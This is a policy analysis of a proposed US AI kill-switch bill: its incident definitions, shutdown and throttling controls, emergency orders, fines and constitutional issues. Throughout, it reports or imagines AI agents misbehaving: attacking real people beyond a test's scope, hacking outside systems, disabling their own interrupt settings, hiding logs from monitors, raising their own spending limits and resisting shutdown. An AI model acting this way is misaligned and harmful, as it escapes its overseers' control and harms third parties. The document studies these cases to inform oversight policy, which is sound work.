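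Without the exclusion, this would most naturally be a loss-of-control scenario. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet for attacks or manipulating people, so Mythos 5 did not disobey an instruction on those points, but the general definition requires only an unintended goal. Concealment would be harder to establish, because the agent hid its purpose from a maintainer and from GitHub, and DHS would have to treat one of them as a "monitoring mechanism". Any order would go to Anthropic, because AISI does not sell AI systems. Restricting Anthropic's customers would have achieved little, since the configuration AISI tested was not on sale.

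AISI and Anthropic both published follow-up studies in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, and calls its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model attacked. During the original run, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. The researchers recreated that run with no internet connection and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

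Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet after about four additions, it usually told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

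The definition of a loss of control depends on the goal that a system "pursues". These results suggest that a model's answers to questions are poor evidence of that goal, so DHS would do better to infer it from what the system did. A company could not escape the definition by showing that its model had described the targets as simulated, because the test is what the developer or operator intended.

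Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that this type of reasoning can make bad behaviour harder for monitoring software to catch, because the software reads an innocent explanation. It is unclear whether this would count as concealment under the bill. The word suggests an attempt to hide something, and a model whose faulty reasoning happens to mislead a monitor may not be trying to hide anything.

### Tests that Anthropic connected to the internet by mistake

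Anthropic's tests raise another question about the exclusion. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

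The environment was never properly controlled, so these tests may not have been red-teaming even at the start. They were still structured tests, and Anthropic could argue that the models did not pursue an unintended goal, because a hacking test is meant to make the model hack something and the mistake was in what the models could reach. DHS could answer that nobody intended them to attack real organisations.

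One of the four cases happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The bill sets no limit on how old an incident can be, so DHS could issue an order months later, although it would have to consider the lack of immediacy.

Lieu cited "unauthorized hacks of other companies" when he called for quick passage of the bill in August, according to an interview that Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) reposted. All the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed by then began in tests.

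### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The sponsors' announcement also claims that the bill addresses the problem behind the June restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department acted because the models' hacking capabilities were so advanced. But the bill's list of covered incidents does not include having advanced capabilities, nor does it include the "insufficient guardrails" that the announcement mentions. The announcement does not allege that either model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown, pursued an unintended goal or caused serious harm.

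The bill might still help indirectly. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident or a violation of law. They could then respond to a warning about hacking without turning a model off for everyone. However, the bill requires only that companies have this ability, and does not expressly let the Secretary order a suspension before an incident has occurred. If a criminal had used Mythos 5 in an attack that cost $100 million, DHS could probably have acted, but only after the damage had occurred.

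### A case that would clearly qualify

An incident could clearly qualify without hurting anyone. In a hypothetical case, an electricity company uses an agent, built on a covered model, to schedule maintenance on a regional grid. Engineers notice strange entries in the schedule and send the command that stops the agent. It keeps running because it has already changed the setting that lets them interrupt it. It has also stopped sending its activity log to the company's monitoring software. The power stays on throughout, and the model's developer cuts off the account forty minutes later.

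The exclusion for tests would not apply, because nobody was running one. The agent interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its actions from a monitoring mechanism and altered a safety restriction without authorisation. DHS could therefore find three of the four kinds of covered incident, all except the one that requires deaths or damage. DHS might still have little reason to order a shutdown, since the developer had already stopped the agent.

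### Criticism and possible amendments

Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, thinks the bill mainly targets "rogue AI". She describes this in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* as systems that fail to respond to human intervention or act autonomously in ways their developers did not intend. Her description fits most of the list but leaves out the misuse that the second kind of event might include. She also thinks Congress may refine the wording on which companies the bill covers.

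CyberScoop's article is more hostile. It attacks the testing exclusion and also objects that CISA would have "far too much discretion" to decide what counts as a risk. The bill limits DHS to four kinds of incident, but the fourth is open enough to give the second objection some force. The complaints that the bill is too narrow and too broad are both partly right, because it might exclude a serious attack that began in a test yet cover a small lapse in everyday use.

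The sponsors' announcement does not mention the testing exclusion. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still quoted the exclusion in its original wording, and the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

Congress could fix most of these problems with two short amendments. The first would end the testing exclusion when a test affects people who have not agreed to take part, or systems whose owners have not agreed. That would remove the main obstacle to covering the Hugging Face and AISI incidents while keeping ordinary red-teaming excluded. The second would require a loss-of-control scenario to involve a real risk of serious harm. That would rule out the agent that edits a software test and bring the bill closer to its sponsors' description. But DHS would then have to assess the danger before acting on an unintended goal, often in the first hours of an incident, when officials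 know the least.

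## How a model would be throttled or shut down, and where that would fail

After a covered incident, DHS could tell a company to restrict or stop a system, but the company could comply only if it already had working controls. The U.S. House text would require every covered company to maintain four abilities. When DHS wrote the off-switch rule, it would also have to consider a wider set of graduated measures, including throttling, but could leave them out.

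### What companies would have to be able to do

A company would have to be able to:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more answers or actions
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary thinks pose a risk
- shut the system down

Customers lose a model when they lose access to it, but the company can still run it internally. Ending users' access would not have affected OpenAI's unreleased prototype, so the company had to stop the model itself.

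The bill does not explain how shutting a system down would differ from stopping its inference. A shutdown could also mean halting training, as OpenAI did with the prototype, or turning off the software around the model, such as scheduled tasks that would otherwise keep running. Engineers would need to know which, so DHS should define the term in its rule.

The graduated measures are meant for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident, and they should match how severe and immediate the risk is. They are:

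- throttling or otherwise changing the system's inference rate, its users' access or its share of computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

Since throttling is only on this second list, DHS could write a rule that omits it, and a company could then comply without being able to slow a model down. DHS could probably still order throttling in an emergency, because the bill says that an emergency order "may include" the four required actions and does not limit DHS to them. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that DHS could order a slowdown, which is a fair reading, but the company might have had no duty to prepare for one.

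In practice, the gap may be small for companies that sell access through an API, since they commonly limit how many requests each customer can send. It could be larger for models that a company runs only internally, because nobody is buying a fixed allowance.

Lieu presents the bill as a series of graduated steps, but of the four required abilities, only the suspension of particular accounts and patterns of use is clearly a partial measure. Most of the steps in between would exist only if DHS put them in its rule. DHS would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but those are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, 90 days later than the rule, so companies might have to build their controls before they saw the guidance.

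Throttling would be most useful against an attack that takes many steps. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers over about three days. If OpenAI had cut the agents' inference rate to a tenth, the same work might have taken a month, assuming the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Hugging Face's staff would have had far longer to find them. Throttling would do little where one answer, such as a workable design for a pathogen, is enough to cause harm.

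### Where "deployment corrections" comes from

The heading of the bill's main section refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper uses it for the steps a developer can take when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Much of its approach comes from how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins.

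The paper is probably the bill's source. The bill does not cite it, but the two share an unusual phrase and their measures overlap. The drafters may have found the idea second-hand in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which repeats the phrase and the same five types of measure.

| Type of measure in O'Brien and colleagues | Examples | Among the bill's required abilities? | Among its graduated measures? |
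|---|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking some users, or keeping access only for approved ones | Yes | Yes, as changes to users' access |
| Access frequency limits | Capping prompts, users or applications | No | Yes, as throttling |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering answers, limiting how far an agent can act alone | No | Yes |
| Use case restrictions | Banning high-stakes uses, limiting access to tools | Partly, through "use pattern" | Partly, through capabilities |
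| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting power, destroying it | Yes, except destruction | Yes, except destruction |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering a model's answers when the danger is biological or chemical designs, and limiting how often it can be used when the harm depends on volume, as with mass-produced misinformation. They also count destroying a model as an extreme form of shutdown, but a company under an emergency order could not do that because it would have to preserve the weights.

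The paper discusses allowlists, which keep a model available to approved customers, such as an emergency service, after everyone else has lost access. The bill does not mention allowlists, although "altering" user access is broad enough to include one. The US government used something similar when it let a limited group of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, as American Companies reported. Fable 5's customers had to wait several more days.

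O'Brien and colleagues treat these measures as one part of a longer process. Before an incident, a company would decide what should trigger a response and who could order it. It would monitor its models for those triggers, and after a shutdown it would test the repaired model before releasing it again. The bill would require many of these measures but leave most of that process to the companies or to DHS's rule.

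### Following one request through a hosted model

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital records program to summarise a patient's notes. The program, made by a software company, sends the notes over the internet to a frontier model and displays the reply. Each of the bill's measures would interrupt this exchange at a different point.

The request arrives with a digital key that identifies the software company's account. The developer can suspend a customer by refusing requests that carry its key. But because the account belongs to the software company, not to the nurse or the hospital, suspending it would cut off every hospital that uses the program. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the people using a customer's application are harder to identify than the customer.

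A developer can restrict users only as narrowly as its information about them allows, which is why the June order about foreign nationals cut off every user of Fable 5. A developer might have the same trouble if DHS told it to spare hospitals and it did not know which accounts served them.

**The interface.** If the account is in good standing, the request passes to software that decides how to handle it. This software can reject requests above a set limit, look for suspicious patterns of use, or remove the model's access to tools such as a web browser. It can also send the request to another model. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) explains that Anthropic designed Fable 5 so that its older Opus 4.8 would answer questions on some sensitive topics. A developer could use the same mechanism to send all requests to an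 earlier version.

**The server cluster.** The request then goes to a group of servers that hold copies of the weights in memory and produce the summary. The developer can assign fewer chips to the model, slow it down, or stop the programs that run it. O'Brien and colleagues also list cutting power to the relevant part of the data centre. Controls at this level can also stop a company's internal agents, which may never use the customer interface. But the company has to know where every copy is running, and OpenAI missed one version in its prototype's family for several days in July.

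**The partner cloud.** The software company might instead buy access to the model through a cloud company such as Amazon. The account, the interface and the servers would then be Amazon's, and the developer might have to ask Amazon to act.

Anthropic did this in June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time it received the directive as 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Amazon later told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) dates the notice to 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the directive arrived. Access may have ended before the notice went out, since the notice doesn't give the time of the cut-off.

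Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June and that Anthropic's own customers regained access the next day. But American Companies wrote at the time that there was no confirmed date for the model's return to the partner clouds run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Copies on other people's computers

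Amazon cooperated in June, and a large cloud company would have strong reasons to do so again. The bill would still put the duty on the covered company. That company would need a contract that lets it demand a shutdown and a reliable way to check that the shutdown had happened. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner holding a model's weights to follow their decisions. They add that a cloud company may be able to remove a model completely but not restrict particular features, which only the developer can do. If a developer's link to its partner failed during an incident, the partner might have no way to limit the model except by shutting it down completely.

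A copy inside a customer's own data centre would be harder to control. If a bank ran a model on a network with no outside connection, a remote command could not reach it, and the developer would have to phone the bank. The developer could build in a licence that expires unless someone renews it, but the model might then stop during an ordinary network fault. The bill does not specify whether a phone call and a contract would count as a "technical capability".

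A developer that releases a model's weights can do almost nothing to throttle the model or shut it down, whether or not the bill covers that developer. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because they consider restrictions "largely unenforceable" once anyone can download a copy. They do see a role for cloud companies, which own the big clusters where most large-scale use of AI runs. A government could ask these companies to find and stop a dangerous open model, much as it can have the servers behind an illegal website taken down. This would not affect people who run the model on their own hardware.

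That independence can also be useful, as it was to Hugging Face's staff when they analysed the July attack. A hospital could keep an open-weight model as a backup, because no company or official could switch it off remotely.

Someone who stole a model's weights would have no intention of following an order to throttle it or shut it down. DHS could act if a model gained access to its own weights without authorisation, because the bill gives that as an example of a loss of control. But an order to the developer would stop only the copies that the developer runs. If a copy had already been stolen, shutting down the original could remove a way to study the stolen one, which is a good reason for the bill to require companies to preserve the weights.

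O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a leak at one company forces a shutdown at another. Attackers use the first company's leaked model to find ways around the filters on the second company's stronger model. The second company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but withdraws the model from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The shutdown works, but the company's customers lose access because of a leak it could not have prevented.

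If a rogue model had spread to computers in many countries, few options would remain except drastic ones. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer examined measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach. One was a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics across a very large area. He found that every option had significant limitations and risks.

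### Agents already at work elsewhere

An agent can act on one computer while its model runs on another. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but a model under OpenAI's control made each decision. Stopping inference would have stopped the agents everywhere at once, without anyone needing access to Hugging Face's machines. The bill's off switch would work best in this situation, which is so far the usual one.

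Stopping the agents would not undo what they had done. A program an agent has installed can keep running without the model, and a stolen password still works. An agent could also have used a stolen account to start a second agent on a rival company's model, and an order to the first developer would not affect that second agent. The bill requires a company that receives an order to notify its operators and users as far as it can. It does not expressly require a warning to outsiders who would have to clean up their systems after an agent entered them.

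Some models have also resisted being switched off in experiments, as Semafor noted when the bill appeared, so the controls need to run on systems the model cannot change.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a loss of control as an AI evading its creators' control and acquiring resources by itself. By that stage, an order to the developer might come too late. The bill's much broader definition would let DHS act while a misbehaving agent was still on its developer's servers, when an order could work.

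*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, 2025) similarly warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. It also describes ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, as necessary but possibly insufficient.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would start earlier, by limiting where and how companies deploy a system. For instance, an electricity company might let an agent propose changes to the grid but require an engineer to make them. This limit reduces the harm the agent can do before anyone tries to shut it down.

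### The time between noticing and acting

In the summer's incidents, stopping the agents took much less time than noticing them. A faster kill switch would have saved the UK AI Security Institute less than an hour and made little difference to OpenAI.

Some failures happen too fast for people to confer. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Stock exchanges and nuclear plants use automatic shutdowns that trigger when a measurement crosses a set limit. A developer could do the same for a model, but it would have to choose the limit carefully, because too strict a limit would cause false alarms that interrupt customers and that staff learn to ignore, while too loose a limit would fail to trigger a shutdown when one was needed.

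The bill would not require automatic triggers or specify who inside a company could use the manual ones. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers. By 5 a.m. the security team realizes that something is seriously wrong, but the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The team's leader shuts the model down without them, because the company's plan already gives her that authority.

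OpenAI's responders had the means to end a test run after the security alert of 27 June, but they had no rule requiring them to do so for that kind of alert. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry as a whole lacked clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The bill would set a threshold for DHS to issue an order, but it would not set one for a company's night shift to act before DHS knew about the incident.

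Governments would need practice too. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and then recommend a response. Officials using the bill would also have to identify whose model was responsible, since an order has to go to a particular company. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's models had attacked it until OpenAI told it.

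### Hospitals, banks and utilities

Without the summary, the nurse could read the notes herself. Other uses, such as a bank's fraud checks or a utility's maintenance schedule, would be harder to replace at short notice. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

The June withdrawal of Fable 5, three days after it went on sale, is a mild example. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure Foundry and GitHub Copilot lost the model, sessions in progress began to fail, and new requests fell back to another model. Willing quotes Alistair Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, as saying that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, but she reports no harm to patients.

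The lack of reported harm is not very reassuring, because no hospital can build its routines around a model in three days. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two older withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many services depended on either. Anthropic's other models also stayed online in June. Suspending a model that thousands of organisations had used daily for a year, along with its earlier versions, would be a much harder test.

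Nadia Kadhim, who directs the European research non-profit Aithos, told Willing that hospitals, energy providers and banks could lose necessary services without notice or a right of appeal. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a wave of technology failures in November that disrupted email, air travel and banking. It does not attribute the disruption to the loss of an AI model, so it is only a loose guide to how widely such a loss might spread.

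The bill tells DHS to consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure" when it writes the off-switch rule, but does not repeat this instruction for emergency orders. Action under an emergency order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which concerns the danger of leaving a system on, not the harm from turning it off. Any sensible Secretary would weigh both, but Congress could make this a duty by repeating the line in the part on emergency orders. That would help most if a model had done something alarming but harmless and a power company depended on it.

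The bill's other protection is a suggestion that operations relying on a model switch to a backup or an earlier version. A developer can keep an older model ready, but a user such as a hospital would have to arrange its own backup, which the bill does not require. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing backup plans into contracts, with other software or human staff ready to take over.

An earlier version might not be a good substitute. If it can take in less text at once, it will reject a long patient record that the newer model could read. It may also share the fault that caused the shutdown, and then the developer would have to withdraw both. A model from a different company avoids that problem, and TechRepublic suggests that businesses keep one ready to take over immediately. But if a large developer's customers all switched to the same rival within an hour, the rival might not have enough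 chips to serve them.

Keeping only hospitals and utilities connected would reduce the damage if the danger came from other users, but if the model itself were at fault, they would still be exposed to it. In the hypothetical case of the hijacked requests, customers on the approved list kept receiving corrupted answers until the security team shut the whole model down.

### Bill Gates's objection

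Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the debate over kill switches is misdirected. In an NBC interview on 27 September, he said that AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that the discussion showed "how nontechnical various people are". Giella reports that he would prefer mandatory monitoring. According to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026), he is more immediately worried about people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

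Gates supports regulation. KSL's *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* reports that he asked Congress to pass a law in the same interview. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'A billion deaths'* that he considers self-regulation inadequate as well. TechSpot reported that he has also called for a mandatory review before companies release systems that can help create dangerous molecules.

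His factual claim is half right. In July, OpenAI's agents did take administrator control of a cluster of Hugging Face's machines by themselves, but OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing. Gates himself counts AI systems operating beyond their creators' control among the industry's warning signs, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says tech executives are privately terrified of AI*. That seems to contradict the idea that only non-technical people worry about the off switch.

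The bill's supporters put more weight on where the technology is heading. Lieu gave his warning about systems that resist human intervention two months before Gates's interview. Giella also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, who said in November that the most advanced AI was becoming harder to control and called for Congress to pass the bill. Neither was responding to Gates, but their argument is a reply to his "not yet", because a company can build and test an off switch much more easily while its models still obey it.

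Gates has the stronger argument on monitoring. OpenAI needed earlier warning more than it needed another way to stop its agents, and the bill would not require companies to look for incidents. The 15-day reporting deadline would start only when a company became aware of an incident, so a company that watched its models less closely would have less to report. But monitoring alone is not enough, as the alert of 27 June showed, and a law could require both monitoring and a way to stop models.

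The bill would also do more about human misuse than Gates's remarks suggest. A company that can suspend an account or a pattern of use can cut off a criminal as well as a rogue agent, at least on models it hosts. But it would have to catch the criminal early. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains the design for a dangerous pathogen and circulates it. Closing the account would then prevent further requests without recovering the design.

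## How an emergency order would be issued, checked, appealed and enforced

One official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, would decide whether to issue an emergency order, and the order would take effect before any court reviewed it. The U.S. House text covers the whole procedure in under three pages. A hypothetical case shows how the deadlines would fit together.

Suppose the bill is law and DHS has written its rules. A developer called Alder takes in $36.5 billion a year, most of it from one model. Several banks use agents built on that model to pay their suppliers. On Wednesday 1 March 2028, Alder's engineers discover that some of these agents have been raising their own spending limits and deleting the log entries that would have revealed it. Although no money is missing, this is a covered incident because the agents changed a safety restriction without permission and hid the change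 from monitoring software.

| Date in 2028 | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 1 March | Alder becomes aware of the incident | 15 days to report it, until 16 March |
| Friday 3 March | Alder reports the incident to DHS | Met |
| Monday 6 March, 10 a.m. | The Secretary orders Alder to stop the agents making payments | None |
| Wednesday 8 March, 10 a.m. | Alder's last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
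| Monday 13 March | Last day for the Secretary to answer a petition filed on 8 March | Five days after the petition |
| Friday 5 May | Last day for Alder to go to the appeals court | 60 days after the order |

### From the report to the order

The Secretary could start from a complaint by one of the banks, without waiting for Alder's report, because the bill does not link the power to issue an order to the duty to report.

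Before issuing an order, the Secretary, acting through the Director of CISA, would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Neither could veto the order, and the Secretary would not have to consult Alder. Monique Bhargava of Reed Smith told TechTarget that when and how to use these powers is "a government decision, not a private-entity decision". Alder could still switch the agents off on 1 March without an order. An order issued after that might only require it to keep them off until it had fixed the fault.

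The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Stopping payments by these agents would be easy to defend, but shutting down the model for every customer would be much harder, since nobody has lost money and the fault affects one kind of use.

### Carrying out the order and checking it

Once it received the order, Alder would have to do three things "as soon as practicable": preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did); tell operators and users, as far as it could, about the order and how it might affect them; and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order.

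The duty to preserve records would begin only with the order. Alder could let its logs expire between 1 and 6 March without violating the bill, although they might be the best evidence of what the agents had done. Congress could fix this by starting the duty when a company learns of an incident.

The bill never explicitly requires the company to obey the order. The duty to confirm that the company has carried out the order implies this requirement, and a court would almost certainly read the bill that way. Still, it is odd to leave the requirement implicit when the daily fine for a violation is $20 million.

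After Alder's confirmation, DHS would have to check compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. Without a confirmation, DHS would not have this duty and would have to rely on its general power to investigate, which includes subpoenas for documents and sworn testimony. Checking that a bank's agents have stopped making payments is easy, but proving that no copy of a model is running anywhere is much harder, as OpenAI found in July.

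The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report that names the company, explains the finding behind the order and lists each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report, so DHS might lift an order before Congress learns the reasons for it.

### The appeal

Alder would have until 10 a.m. on 8 March to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The petition would not suspend the order, so the agents would stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as denied.

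Alder would have only 48 hours, which its engineers would spend stopping the agents and working out what had gone wrong while its lawyers tried to argue about facts nobody had yet established. Most companies would probably file a short petition by the deadline and send the evidence later, but the Secretary would have no duty to consider the late evidence.

The company could also ask the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The 60 days would run from the order, not from the Secretary's answer. The bill does not require a company to petition the Secretary first, so Alder's lawyers could go to court on the afternoon of 6 March.

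A court-ordered pause may be the only realistic hope of quick relief from an emergency order. Federal appeals courts can generally pause an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not take that power away. But it sets no deadline for the court to rule, and a full review could take months. Appeals courts also normally work from the agency's written record and do not hear witnesses. The bill does not require the Secretary to give written reasons or evidence with the order, so the judges might have little to review in the first few days.

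### Fines and lawsuits

DHS could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating the part of the bill on emergency orders, and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as reporting an incident late. The department would first have to give the company reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The fine might come months after the violation, but it would cover every day of the violation.

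If Alder defied the order for seven days, it could owe up to $140 million, or $20 million a day. That is at most a fifth of its average daily revenue of $100 million. The penalty should still be enough to make Alder obey this order, which covers only one kind of payment agent, a small part of its business.

The maximum fine of $20 million a day might not be enough to make Alder obey a DHS order to shut down a model that brought in $80 million a day. Alder would lose $80 million of revenue a day by obeying and $20 million by refusing. Obeying would cost it less than $80 million in profit, because switching the model off would save some computing costs, and openly defying the government might also lose it customers. Even so, the fine would be weakest against the largest companies when they faced the most drastic orders. A company that only just met the bill's revenue test, with $500 million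 a year, would bring in about $1.4 million a day from its model, and the maximum fine would be more than 14 times that amount.

The Secretary could also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue in federal district court. The bill would allow this even when the Secretary believed a violation was only "about to occur". A judge could then order Alder to comply. Defying that order would be contempt of court, and the bill doesn't limit the penalties for contempt, so a company like Alder would probably fear the lawsuit more than the fine.

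In setting a fine, DHS would have to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how far the company was to blame, the company's record, its good-faith efforts to comply, and whether it had voluntarily disclosed the violation. Alder's early report on 3 March would not count as such disclosure, because it revealed the incident and not the later defiance.

Under the bill, a violation does not count if it is trivial or caused by a "technical defect", provided the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The wording does not require a violation caused by a defect to be minor. Suppose Alder tries to shut down a model, but a software fault keeps one group of servers running. If Alder repairs the fault 29 days after finding it, it could argue that it never violated the order, although the model ran the whole time. OpenAI's delay in shutting down the last version of its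 prototype might have qualified too. The grace period makes sense for paperwork and routine maintenance of the off switch, but Congress should exclude emergency orders from it.

### Whether DHS could impose the fines itself

The way DHS would impose fines raises a constitutional problem that Congress could easily avoid. The Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury trial in many civil cases. The Congressional Research Service briefing *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains two recent Supreme Court decisions on when that right applies to federal agency fines.

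In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house hearings. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies between $12 million and about $80 million each over their customers' location data. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Court allowed the FCC's fines because they were not binding. A company could refuse to pay, and the government could then collect only by winning a new jury trial, where the FCC's findings would carry no weight.

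The AI bill lets the Secretary "assess" a fine after a hearing, but does not specify how DHS would collect it or whether the company could have a jury trial. A company would argue that this resembles the scheme in *Jarkesy*. DHS could answer that the Court has let agencies decide cases involving new legal duties unlike older common-law claims, and a duty to shut down an AI model is new. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court treated the type of remedy as the most important factor in *Jarkesy*, and civil fines are a classic legal remedy.

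Congress could remove most of the doubt by copying the FCC's procedure. That would slow fines and give the Justice Department more control over which ones the government pursued. It would not weaken the shutdown order, which is closer to an injunction, a remedy judges have traditionally granted without a jury.

### What the public would learn

Nonpublic information that a company submitted to DHS under the bill would be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state, local and tribal public-records laws. Companies might report security flaws more frankly if rivals and hackers could not get the details through a records request. But journalists and researchers could not get the reports either, and the bill would not require DHS to publish even a yearly count of incidents.

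The orders would be harder to keep secret. If DHS shut down a popular model, its developer might have to notify hundreds of millions of users. The public could then know about the shutdown but not the reason for it.

### Whether the power would apply from the first day

The order power would probably take effect as soon as the bill became law. Unlike the reporting and off-switch duties, it does not depend on a DHS rule, and the bill defines the terms the Secretary would need. The Secretary would still have to determine the market price of cloud computing before applying the $100 million test, but could do that for one obvious case without a full rule.

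For several months, DHS could order a company to shut down a model even though the law did not yet require the company to be able to do so. A company that could not comply would have a good argument for a low fine or none. DHS would also have to learn about incidents without mandatory reports.

That period could last well beyond the bill's 90-day deadline for the rule. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, notes that agencies usually need White House approval before they collect the same information from ten or more people or companies, and that approval can take more than six months. Agencies can skip public comment on a rule if they have "good cause", but courts interpret that exception narrowly. The paper therefore recommends that Congress exempt AI regulators from some of these procedures, but the AI Kill Switch Act contains no such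 exemption.

### Safeguards missing from the text

An emergency order would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down, and the bill has no procedure for lifting one. If Alder repaired its agents in June 2028 and the Secretary refused to let them make payments again, the deadlines for reconsideration and for review by the D.C. Circuit would both have passed. Alder could ask DHS informally to lift the restriction and then perhaps sue over a refusal under general administrative law, but the bill itself would give it no remedy. Congress could solve this problem by making each order lapse after 30 days unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons and a new right of appeal.

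The bill also sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding that an incident has occurred. A court would most likely apply the usual test for agency decisions, which is whether the finding was reasonable and supported by evidence. Agencies can meet that test fairly easily. A low standard makes sense in the first hours of an emergency, when a wrong decision to wait could cause serious harm, but it makes much less sense three months later.

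The Secretary would not need a judge's approval before issuing an order. Requiring prior approval in every case could delay the response to a fast-moving attack, although judges can decide urgent requests within hours. Congress could let orders take effect at once and require the Secretary to obtain a court's approval within a week or two. The government would then have to start the case and carry the burden of proof, which the current text leaves to the company.

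### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away property without due process of law, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Alder could complain that it had no hearing before it lost part of its business and that only the official who issued the order reconsidered it.

The complaint about the missing hearing is the weaker of the two. According to Mark and Scher, courts weigh the company's interest against the government's, and consider both the risk of a mistaken decision and whether extra safeguards would reduce it. When the public is in imminent danger, the Supreme Court has long let officials act before holding a hearing. In 1908, it allowed Chicago to seize diseased food this way. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow similarly fast action against a dangerous AI model, but only if the government has evidence of an impending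 emergency. They support restrictions on dangerous AI, and they were writing about licences in 2025, before the bill existed, so a court might be less sympathetic to DHS than their analysis suggests.

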